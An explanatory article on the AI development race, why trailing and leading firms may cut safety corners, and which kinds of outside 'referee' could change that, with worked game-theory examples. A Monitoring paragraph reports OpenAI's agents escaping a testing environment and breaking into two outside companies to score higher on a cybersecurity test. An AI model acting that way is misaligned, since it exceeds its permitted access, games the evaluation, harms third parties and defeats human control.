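# Referees for the AI development race: designing outside oversight when trailing firms are tempted to cut safety corners

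## Background: the AI race and the call for a referee

A few companies, known as frontier developers, build AI models that are among the most capable yet made. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI usually count as well. Tech Policy Press lists all five among the companies that have agreed to let a US government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models. Meta and several Chinese developers also compete.

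Each of these companies wants to be ahead of the others, but safety work delays releases. Many people, including the heads of some of these companies, have therefore asked for a referee, a body outside the competing firms that judges their safety conduct and can impose consequences.

### What the companies race for

A race here means a competition in which being first or ahead brings a much larger reward than coming later. The prize that frontier developers talk about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, and thinks it is probably only a few years away. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's definition, which is AI that can outperform humans across most economically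 valuable work. The two companies therefore set different thresholds for reaching AGI.

They do not need to, because there is plenty to win along the way. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and estimates the total market open to it at $30 trillion. A lead could also help a firm pull further ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If that is right, the firm with the best model also has the best tool for making a better one, and second place is worth less than it would be in an ordinary market.

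Governments are also racing each other. According to Axios, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that China would not pause, and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters." A referee with authority over only American companies would not resolve the race between governments.

### What it means to cut corners

Cutting corners means skipping, shortening or weakening safety work to move faster or spend less. The phrase is vague unless the reader knows what safety work involves.

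Much of it is testing before release. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it can automate research in ways that speed up the other dangers. Hassabis adds tests for deception and for attempts to get around the model's restrictions, and would give outside reviewers up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is a long time in this industry. In early July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), OpenAI was still preparing to roll out GPT-5.6, and by September it had released GPT-6 Astra. A developer in a hurry can run fewer tests, test an unfinished version of the model, or release it before anyone understands the results.

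Safeguards are measures that stop a finished model from helping with something dangerous, such as training it to refuse or filtering out harmful requests. Developers test them by red teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to get past them. A weak filter saves money and annoys fewer customers, and outsiders may not notice the weakness until someone exploits it.

Security is even less visible. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. Amodei wants developers to protect their weights and hire people to attempt break-ins, and Hassabis wants them to vet key staff. As long as no one steals the weights, a company can put off all of these measures for a year without outsiders seeing any difference.

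Monitoring, finally, means watching what models do, both when customers use them and inside the company. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows why this is needed. The company's own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its model development. The account doesn't show that haste caused the escape, but a company that pauses to respond properly loses time to rivals that keep going.

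A checklist of this kind is limited because nobody yet has a reliable method for part of the work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Neglecting the research that might produce such methods is also a way of cutting corners, and probably the hardest for an outsider to detect. A referee can confirm fairly easily that a test took place, but has to use judgement to decide whether the company looked hard enough or put enough people on the unsolved problems.

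### Why no firm slows down alone

Companies that worry about accidents may still take risks, because each firm's best choice depends on how it affects the firm's position against its rivals. Economists call this a collective action problem. Every firm would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by not holding back. The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma, and a small example shows how it arises.

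Suppose two equally strong firms compete for a prize worth 100. If both or neither cut corners, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one cuts corners, it moves faster and its chance rises to 80%. Each firm that cuts corners also adds 20 percentage points to the probability of an accident that destroys the prize for both. These numbers are invented to illustrate a pattern, and they give the following average payoffs.

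| | Firm B is careful | Firm B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 16, B gets 64 |
| Firm A cuts corners | A gets 64, B gets 16 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

The 64 is an 80% chance of no accident, times an 80% chance of winning, times 100. The 30 is a 60% chance of no accident, times a 50% chance of winning, times 100.

If B is careful, A gets 50 by being careful and 64 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 16 by being careful and 30 by cutting them too. Either way, A gets 14 more by cutting corners, and the same holds for B. So both cut corners and get 30 each, when both would have gotten 50 by being careful. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or ignorant. Promising to be careful does not help much, since each firm gains by breaking its promise.

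A referee helps by changing the payoffs. If cutting corners carries an average penalty of more than 14, care becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A referee that catches only half of all violations therefore needs a penalty above 28 for each one it catches. The penalty has to apply to both firms, because a firm that accepts it alone will take care while its rival cuts corners, and will get only 16.

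In the example, if each careless firm added more than 37.5 percentage points to the risk of an accident, both firms would do better by taking care, even without a referee. So the dilemma arises when firms think their own shortcuts add some risk, but not too much. It can also arise when the risk is large but most of the harm would fall on other people, since a firm counts only its own losses. In that case, even the level of care that suits both firms may be too low for everybody else.

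Axios calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, and 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In the model that political economist Wioletta Dziuda describes in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, individual firms may prefer a slower and safer race that competition prevents.

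In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei agrees that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but he also describes an opposing "race to the top." Job candidates choose the more responsible company and tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take an interest in the same practices. This would add a reward for good conduct to the table, and the dilemma would disappear if the reward exceeded 14. The reward could be that large, but Amodei says the effect works best for a company in the lead, and by the autumn of 2026 he was also asking for legislation.

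### From Musk's remark to the plans of 2026

The call for an AI "referee" goes back at least to 13 September 2023, when a group of US senators held the first of their AI Insight Forums. The all-day meeting was open to the entire Senate, according to *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2023). More than 60 senators attended, along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk told reporters afterwards that it was "important for us to have a referee". Euronews' *Elon Musk calls for AI 'referee' as tech moguls gather* reports that he compared this to sport and said a regulator would make sure companies acted safely and in the public interest.

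Fortune (2023) reported that when Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked everyone present whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, every hand went up. But Senator Mike Rounds, one of the hosts, said Congress was "absolutely not" ready to write a law, and Musk agreed that it was "not yet" ready for the referee's role, according to FOX Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’*. Senator Josh Hawley asked why anyone would invite the biggest monopolists in the world to advise Congress on how to make them more money.

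For the next two years, even safety-minded companies asked for something weaker than a referee. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have missed the real dangers. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. His account is somewhat self-interested, as any company's would be, but the worry about writing laws before the risks are understood is fair.

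Events in 2026 weakened it. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The US government, which had favoured a hands-off approach, intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. Altman had already said in February that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

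Amodei then published a written plan in June, followed by Altman in the *Financial Times* on 1 July and Hassabis on 14 July. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, this was the first time the heads of all three companies had put the same diagnosis and similar remedies in writing. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to take the lead. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found the same agreement and the same main split, over how much of the job Washington itself should do. Axios brought back the word "referee", which Hassabis never uses in his proposal, by asking whether government should be the "sole final referee".

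The value of this convergence is open to doubt. Critics revived Hawley's 2023 complaint in a more careful form, fearing regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, but a start-up may not. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The first national commitment to follow, an accord that company heads signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, was only "morally binding". Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the accord created no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

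### Three jobs under one name

People who agree that AI needs a referee may still want quite different things, because the word covers at least three jobs.

Musk had in mind someone who enforces common rules. The referee checks whether a company has crossed a set line, and a violation has consequences. Amodei's June proposal, which would let government block the release of a model that fails its tests, is an example. This kind of referee can judge each company separately and does not need to know who is ahead. But it does need a defensible line, and for some of the risks none exists yet.

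A referee might instead rank competitors by safety, which is closer to what a gymnastics judge does. US congressman Sam Liccardo (2026) uses "referee" in this sense, in contrast to "regulator", in *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*. A referee who ranks companies doesn't have to decide how safe is safe enough, but the scores have to be comparable across companies, and the top-ranked company may still be careless if the others are worse.

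The referee's remaining job is to set the pace for all firms. In motor racing, a safety car does this after a crash, and no driver may overtake it. Amodei's September essay asked for something similar in AI, and Altman and Musk both backed the call (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman wants government, not any one company, to make the decision, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Who decides matters partly because a slowdown can preserve the firms' current ranking. Karpf stresses that Amodei, who proposed the slowdown, runs the company currently in the lead.

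A single body could do more than one of these jobs. The one Hassabis proposes would start by reviewing models and could later coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if things became serious enough. The jobs require different powers, though. A review in the 30 days before release suits a referee who enforces product rules, but it comes too late for one who sets the pace if the main worry is what companies do with their models internally months before release. To oversee that internal use, Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with access like an employee's. He also notes that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support, a problem that does not arise when a referee only scores each firm's tests. Who should run the body, who should pay for it and how strict it should be depend on which job it has.

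One argument for a referee is that trailing firms are the most tempted to cut safety corners, because they are likely to lose the race if they work as carefully as the leader and so have the most to gain from extra speed. On this view, the leader cannot stay careful for long with such rivals behind it, so someone outside the race has to hold all the firms to a common standard.

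## Checking whether the firm behind gains most from cutting corners

### Who makes the argument and what it assumes

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give the clearest plain-language statement of this argument in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which studies when states deploy a dangerous technology before learning how to make it safe. They compare the rivals to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cheat if someone might well catch them, and runners who are far behind give up. The likely cheat is a runner in between, who can still win but only by cutting a corner, and who may push the front-runner to take more risks too.

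Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made a similar point about companies in a January 2025 post. He wrote that even if one lab wants to develop AGI responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up ..." and that this pushes everyone to speed up (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

The argument is convenient for whoever is ahead. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big US labs are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check each of its premises:

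1. Cutting corners buys speed.
2. Extra speed raises a trailing firm's chance of winning by more than it raises the leader's.
3. A trailing firm has less to lose if things go wrong.
4. Much of the harm falls on other people.

Every firm, including the leader, has a reason to take too much risk because other people bear some of the harm. If trailing firms are more tempted than leaders, it must be because they gain more from speed or have less to lose.

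Safety work takes time, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a developer who ignored safety could build AGI sooner and more easily. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) adds that safety limits can make a product perform worse, and that a responsible company may have to give up some profitable products.

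### A worked example

Suppose two firms compete for a single prize, and a firm that is m months behind wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(m/3)),

where e is about 2.718 and m is negative for the leader. Two level firms each have a 50% chance. A firm three months behind has a 27% chance, and at six months this falls to 12%. Cutting corners moves a firm forward by two months, but adds a 10% chance that a win is worthless, perhaps because the winning model causes a disaster. All these numbers are invented.

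With a six-month gap and a careful rival, cutting corners raises the trailing firm's expected share of the prize but lowers the leader's. If both firms are careful, the trailing firm's expected share is 0.119 and the leader's is 0.881. If only the trailing firm cuts corners, the gap shrinks to four months and its chance of winning rises to 0.209. The 10% chance that its win is worthless reduces its expected share to 0.188, still more than 50% above what it gets by being careful. If only the leader cuts corners, its lead grows to eight months and its chance of winning rises to 0.935, but the same 10% risk reduces its expected share to 0.842.

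The table gives each firm's expected share at other gaps, always with a careful rival.

| Gap in months | Trailing firm is careful | Trailing firm cuts corners | Leader is careful | Leader cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.595 | 0.500 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 0.339 | 0.450 | 0.661 | 0.712 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.188 | 0.881 | 0.842 |
| 12 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.982 | 0.892 |
| 18 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.998 | 0.899 |

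Most of the difference between the two firms comes from what they have to lose. At six months, the extra speed adds about 9 percentage points to the trailing firm's chance of winning and 5 to the leader's. But the risk of a worthless win takes away only 2 points from the trailing firm, because it probably wasn't going to win anyway, and 9 from the leader. In return for the two months, the trailing firm would accept up to a 43% chance that its win is worthless, while the leader would accept only about 6%.

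But the trailing firm gains most from cutting corners when it is only about two months behind. At 18 months behind, a shortcut adds just 0.002 to its expected share, so even a tiny penalty would outweigh the gain. This fits the runners who give up. Level firms also gain from cutting corners, as does a leader less than about four months ahead, so both firms are tempted in a close race. In this example, the trailing firm always gains more than the leader.

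### How one firm's shortcut spreads

If the trailing firm cuts corners at the six-month gap, it ends up only four months behind, and the leader's expected share falls from 0.881 to 0.791 if the leader stays careful. If the leader cuts corners too, it gets 0.793. Care was clearly the leader's better choice before the trailing firm cut corners, but now the two choices are nearly tied. A leader that put the risk of its own shortcut at 9% instead of 10% would no longer hesitate to take it, because its expected share would be 0.802.

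If the leader also cuts corners, the gap goes back to six months. The trailing firm now expects 0.107 and the leader 0.793, so both are worse off than when both were careful. But the trailing firm would do even worse by returning to care, because it would then expect only 0.065 against a leader that cuts corners. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same outcome, in which companies match each other's cuts to testing and end up roughly where they started.

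This can happen even if the leader does not know about the shortcut. It sees only that a rival is getting closer, and it would have the same reason to hurry if the rival had simply had a good idea. A referee who showed that the rival had skipped no safety work would therefore not fully reassure the leader. Imitation may add to the pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found in an exploratory analysis that players chose the unsafe option more often after an opponent had done so.

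### Harm to other people

So far the example has counted only the prize. The trailing firm gains 0.069 from its shortcut and the leader loses 0.089, so the two firms together are worse off even without counting the public's losses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the same problem among competing labs, where each lab bears only part of the danger its speed adds.

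A disaster would hurt the company responsible, perhaps badly, but that company would bear only part of the harm. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) warns that any disaster could set off a furious public backlash and an overreaction by regulators, and such a backlash would hit careful companies as well.

In the example, the trailing firm has a 20.9% chance of winning after its shortcut, and a tenth of those wins end in disaster, so the shortcut creates about a 2% chance of disaster. The firm would go back to being careful only if it expected a disaster to cost it more than about 3.3 times the prize, on top of the lost win. Because a company can't pay out more than it owns, lawsuits after a disaster would do little to discourage shortcuts that could cause the very largest ones.

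### When safety work pays for itself

Some safety work improves the product, so a firm that skips it may gain nothing. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has also rewarded companies for building better alignment tools. His main evidence comes from Petri, an AI agent that tests another model in realistic conversations, trying to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery. A separate model scores the results. By this measure, models became substantially better aligned during 2025. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with progress, but calls xAI "a different story altogether."

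Customers push in the same direction. *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes how users get upset when models are unreliable or untrustworthy, and companies hurry to fix the problems. Once one company finds a fix, its rivals have to find one quickly too.

This market pressure works on faults that customers notice. Askell and colleagues explain that buyers can reward safety only if they know how safe a product is, and that even companies and public institutions will struggle to judge complex AI systems. The market therefore rewards the safety work that least needs a referee. Customers will notice a model that lies about its work, but they can't tell that its developer guards the weights badly or that nobody tested whether the model helps with biological weapons.

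It can also be slow. According to *Don't rely on a race to the top*, Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published one. Rinehart also accepts that progress on today's models may not carry over to stronger ones. He was writing in April 2026, three months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment. The claim that cutting corners makes a firm faster is too broad, but it holds for work that customers can't see.

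### Copying instead of rushing

A firm that is behind has ways to catch up besides cutting corners. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers can use the leader's research, learn from its experience of the market, and wait until the rules are clearer. Some researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. In the example, a firm that cut its lag from six months to four by copying would have an expected share of 0.209, compared with 0.188 if it took a shortcut.

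But a firm can both copy and cut corners, and copying can make a shortcut more attractive. A shortcut is worth 0.069 to a firm six months behind, but 0.097 once the gap is four months, because the firm is closer to the prize. Copying removes the motive to rush only if it is so fast and complete that nobody can stay ahead. Gan finds that labs in his model would slow down if they all published their findings at once, but adds that real labs publish late and keep some research private. A deal might achieve more than copying. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the trailing side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

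The firm behind may not need to catch up. The investment strategist Sonali Basak told Axios that "you don't need to be the highest-performing, most expensive model" to succeed (*Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026). This seriously challenges the example, in which second place is worth nothing. If second place were worth more than about 77% of the prize, a firm six months behind would do better to stay careful.

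The same calculation applies to a developer that cares about more than money. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* argues that a developer might prefer a rival's victory to an accident caused by either of them, and so decide that winning isn't worth the loss of safety. Stafford and colleagues make a similar argument about states. They doubt that Britain would give up safety to catch up with a new American weapon, but think Russia might.

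The example also assumes that a few months matter a great deal. Gan uses a curve of the same family, but in his baseline each month of lead counts for less than a quarter as much as in the example. With that figure in the example's formula, a firm six months behind would have an expected share of 0.389 if careful and 0.383 if it cut corners, so cutting corners would no longer raise its expected share. The risks the two firms would accept would also be much more alike. To gain two months, the trailing firm would accept a risk of up to 8.5% and the leader up to 5.4%, compared with 43% and 6% in the original example.

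Gan chose his figure so that the labs in his model would put half their computing power into research, rather than measuring it in a market. His labs still race hard. Nobody knows which curve is closer to the truth. If Amodei is right that AI is now speeding up its own development, a short lead could soon be worth much more than it has been. Without an effect like this, there is little reason to single out trailing firms.

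### Whether a trailing firm's shortcuts matter

A company can be both reckless and competent, so recklessness doesn't guarantee that an AI company will be too badly run to build anything dangerous. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website that opposes building superintelligence, gives two examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about and played down a flaw in the flight controls of the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies were, and still are, giants in competitive industries. Neither was a struggling outsider, so the examples are weaker evidence about firms at the back of a race.

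Recklessness could even help a company reach the front. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (p(doom) is the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that without regulation, cautious labs adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless labs ignore them and pull ahead. If so, a careful firm that leads today may later fall behind. The argument assumes that the new methods slow labs down, so it is weak where safety work also improves the product.

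A more promising objection is that the firm behind has a weaker model, which can do less damage. Gan similarly assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the capability range he studies. If the leader's model is still fairly harmless, a rival's older and weaker one probably is too, even with poor safeguards.

But a trailing firm's model keeps improving. After OpenAI's agents escaped, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. If the leader reaches that level next summer, a firm six months behind will reach it the following winter, possibly with fewer safeguards. The delay helps if others use it to build defences, or if the leader works out how to make such models safe and the trailing firm adopts its methods. A firm that is cutting corners to save time is the least likely to adopt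 them. A trailing firm's shortcuts therefore matter less than the leader's at first, but can matter as much once its own model becomes dangerous.

### Leaders who fear losing their lead

A leading firm is still tempted to cut corners. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep improving their models to justify the multi-trillion-dollar valuations at which they plan to go public. She also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over the next five years. A leader that has promised investors this much growth could be in trouble if it grows too slowly, even if it stays ahead of its rivals.

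A sincere concern for safety can have a similar effect. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, published an open letter on 1 December 2026 about the company's belief that it must lead because no other lab will take the right precautions. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports Zarkesh's view that this belief has sped up the race. A company that thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster has more to lose by coming second, so it will accept more risk to win.

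Fear of a rival can also make more risk seem acceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Both leading and trailing firms can reason this way. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model in January 2025, Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some of its own releases, according to Nolan.

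Askell and colleagues point out that in a race with no finishing line, the front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead over second place grows. In the example, the leader prefers care once it is more than about four months ahead. A firm two months behind is also more tempted to cut corners than one six months behind, so a referee that helped trailing firms catch up could make both sides less careful.

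### A checklist for judging a particular race

The numbers in the example are invented, but someone judging a real race can ask the same questions.

1. How large is the gap? Look for firms close enough that a shortcut could change who wins, and include the leader if its lead is short. A firm that is hopelessly far behind has little to gain. Count all the rivals too, since in the model that the University of Chicago describes, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms join the race.

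2. How much time would the shortcut save? In the example, with a six-month gap and a 10% risk, the trailing firm gains from any shortcut that saves more than 11 days. The leader would need to save about five and a half months. The outside review of up to 30 days that Hassabis proposes is therefore long enough to tempt the trailing firm, but far too short to tempt the leader.

3. What does the firm stand to lose? Include its other businesses, its reputation, and whatever it would earn by coming second. Suppose the 10% risk were of an accident that could happen whether or not the firm won. A firm six months behind would then stay careful if the accident would also destroy an existing business worth about 70% of the prize. A start-up with nothing else to lose may need closer watching than a large company the same distance behind.

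4. Who bears the harm? Ask which accidents would cost the firm customers or land it in court, and which would mostly hurt strangers. The firm has least reason of its own to do safety work that customers can't see and that mainly protects other people, such as guarding a model's weights or testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

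## What formal models of the race predict

The months-behind example covered one firm's choice, mostly with the rival's choice held fixed. In formal models, all the racers choose at once, and the predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no racer can do better by changing only its own. This matters because a leader that expects a rival to take a shortcut may take one first, so the firm with the strongest temptation need not be the one that causes the disaster.

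### A leader only as safe as its lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the model that later papers on AI races keep citing. In it, several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, however small the margin. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

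A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e now stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going just below s − Δ, because it has to make up the whole gap by giving up safety. Its choice is then between two payoffs:

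- If it overtakes, it gets about s − Δ, the probability that its AI works.
- If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e).

The runner-up does better by overtaking when s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the leader can keep its safety as high as Δ/e without tempting the runner-up to overtake. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe.

The paper does not work out the runner-up's safety level, but it follows from the same reasoning. The leader would become safer still unless doing so let the runner-up win, so the runner-up's safety must be below the leader's by exactly the lead, Δ. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the runner-up's is 0. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, they are 0.6 and 0.3.

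The runner-up cuts safety further than the leader does, to zero when enmity is at its maximum of 1. But the runner-up never wins, so its low safety never directly harms anyone. Any disaster comes from the leader, and the probability of one is 70% at maximum enmity.

This means a referee with authority over only some of the teams can make disaster more likely. In this example, the lead is still 0.3 and enmity is still 1, but a rule requires safety of at least 0.5. If the rule binds only the leader, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 70% to about 80%. If it binds only the runner-up, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8 and still win, which cuts the risk to 20%. Binding both teams also gives 20%. So in this model the trailing team most needs a referee, even though the leader would cause the disaster.

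### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. With two teams, enmity of 1 and a capability ceiling of 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by one percentage point, which is half a point across all cases. The gain and the added risk cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

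Once teams learn their own capabilities, the weak ones know they will probably lose, so they have little to lose by cutting safety. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, while one with 0.5 chooses 0.25. Trailing teams therefore cut more corners, but this does limited damage because the more capable team still always wins, so a very unsafe team wins only if its rival is even weaker.

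When both teams' capabilities are public, the danger depends on how close those capabilities are. The leader gives up some safety whenever its lead is less than 1, which happens in three races out of four. Even a highly capable team will give up some safety if its rival is equally capable.

Secrecy can also increase the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and the ceiling is only 0.5, shortcuts count for more than skill, and the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capabilities but 67% when they also know their rivals'. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when teams know neither, but no referee could create that ignorance among companies that publish their test scores.

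The result also depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead decides who wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states racing to use a dangerous military technology, and find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads bring large gains in the chance of victory. In their model, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that discover they are close compete harder. So whether a referee should publish a ranking of capabilities depends partly on how close it would show the competitors to be.

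### Races in which the leader takes the risk

Teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, while Stafford and colleagues let two states wait until they understand the technology better. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy any version of the technology up to its own level, or hold off. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win and the most likely to cause a disaster, but at level 3 the technology is perfectly safe and reliable. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

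Suppose both states are at level 2 and plan to wait for level 3. Each has an even chance of losing, so it expects to lose e/2 on average. If one of them deploys the cautious version now, it ends the race at once with probability p and escapes that expected loss, but it causes a disaster with probability d. Deploying pays if

p × e/2 > d, or equivalently p × e > 2d.

With p at 20% and d at 1%, it pays once enmity is above 0.1. Below that, neither state takes any risk.

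A trailing state at level 1 can deploy only the version at the limit of its knowledge, which is more dangerous than the leader's cautious one. So in a middle range of p × e, the trailing state waits and only the leader may take a risk. In this range, the race becomes more dangerous if the trailing state catches up, because then both states deploy. The trailing state gambles only when p × e is higher still, meaning that it would hate to lose and its inferior technology has a fair chance of winning. At that point, a gap is more dangerous than a tie. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for certain ranges of the other numbers, and their calculations suggest that it holds more widely.

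One of their numerical cases sets enmity at 0.3 and gives the cautious version a 5% risk of disaster each time a state uses it. What happens then depends on how dangerous the most powerful version is:

- Below about 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version they have.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the trailing state waits, while the leader deploys its cautious version.
- Above about 20%, both states wait, and if the trailing state catches up, both deploy the cautious version.

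A safety improvement can therefore backfire. Cutting the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% would make the race as a whole more dangerous, because both states would then use that version. Economists call this risk compensation.

Even when the trailing state is the reckless one, the leader may become less careful and deploy early to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. This is a formal version of the belief that Shaya Zarkesh criticised at Anthropic.

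AI companies are hard to place in this scheme. A company that could live comfortably in second place has low enmity, which suggests that the leader is the one taking risks. But enmity is high if a company's founders think a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, and some founders talk as if they do.

### How the number of firms changes the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI brings "doom" but delays its arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. This result covers the effect of the number of firms, but not the effect of being ahead or behind.

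Firms keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

An example with invented numbers shows how joining a dangerous race can be rational. Two rivals are racing and have a 40% chance of causing a disaster in which everyone would lose 100. A third firm that stays out can expect to lose 40. If it joins, the risk rises to 45%, but it gets a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 30 if there is no disaster. Its expected loss is then 45 and its expected gain is 5.5, for a net loss of 39.5, so it joins, even though it would have been better off if nobody had raced.

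The critical number also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because they can work on both safety and speed, but it makes the outcome more dangerous in a crowded market. A referee that limits computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded market but increase it in a market with few firms.

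Models differ on whether more racers mean more danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), players choose how much of an unsafe activity to engage in, knowing that it threatens them all past some unknown threshold. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but additional players make everyone less reckless. In equilibrium all players choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines what that level can be. This model implies that a referee should look for the most reckless firm, wherever it stands in the race. Polborn is also an author of the AGI paper, so the different predictions come from the two models' assumptions. A rule that blocks new entrants needs more support than either model can provide.

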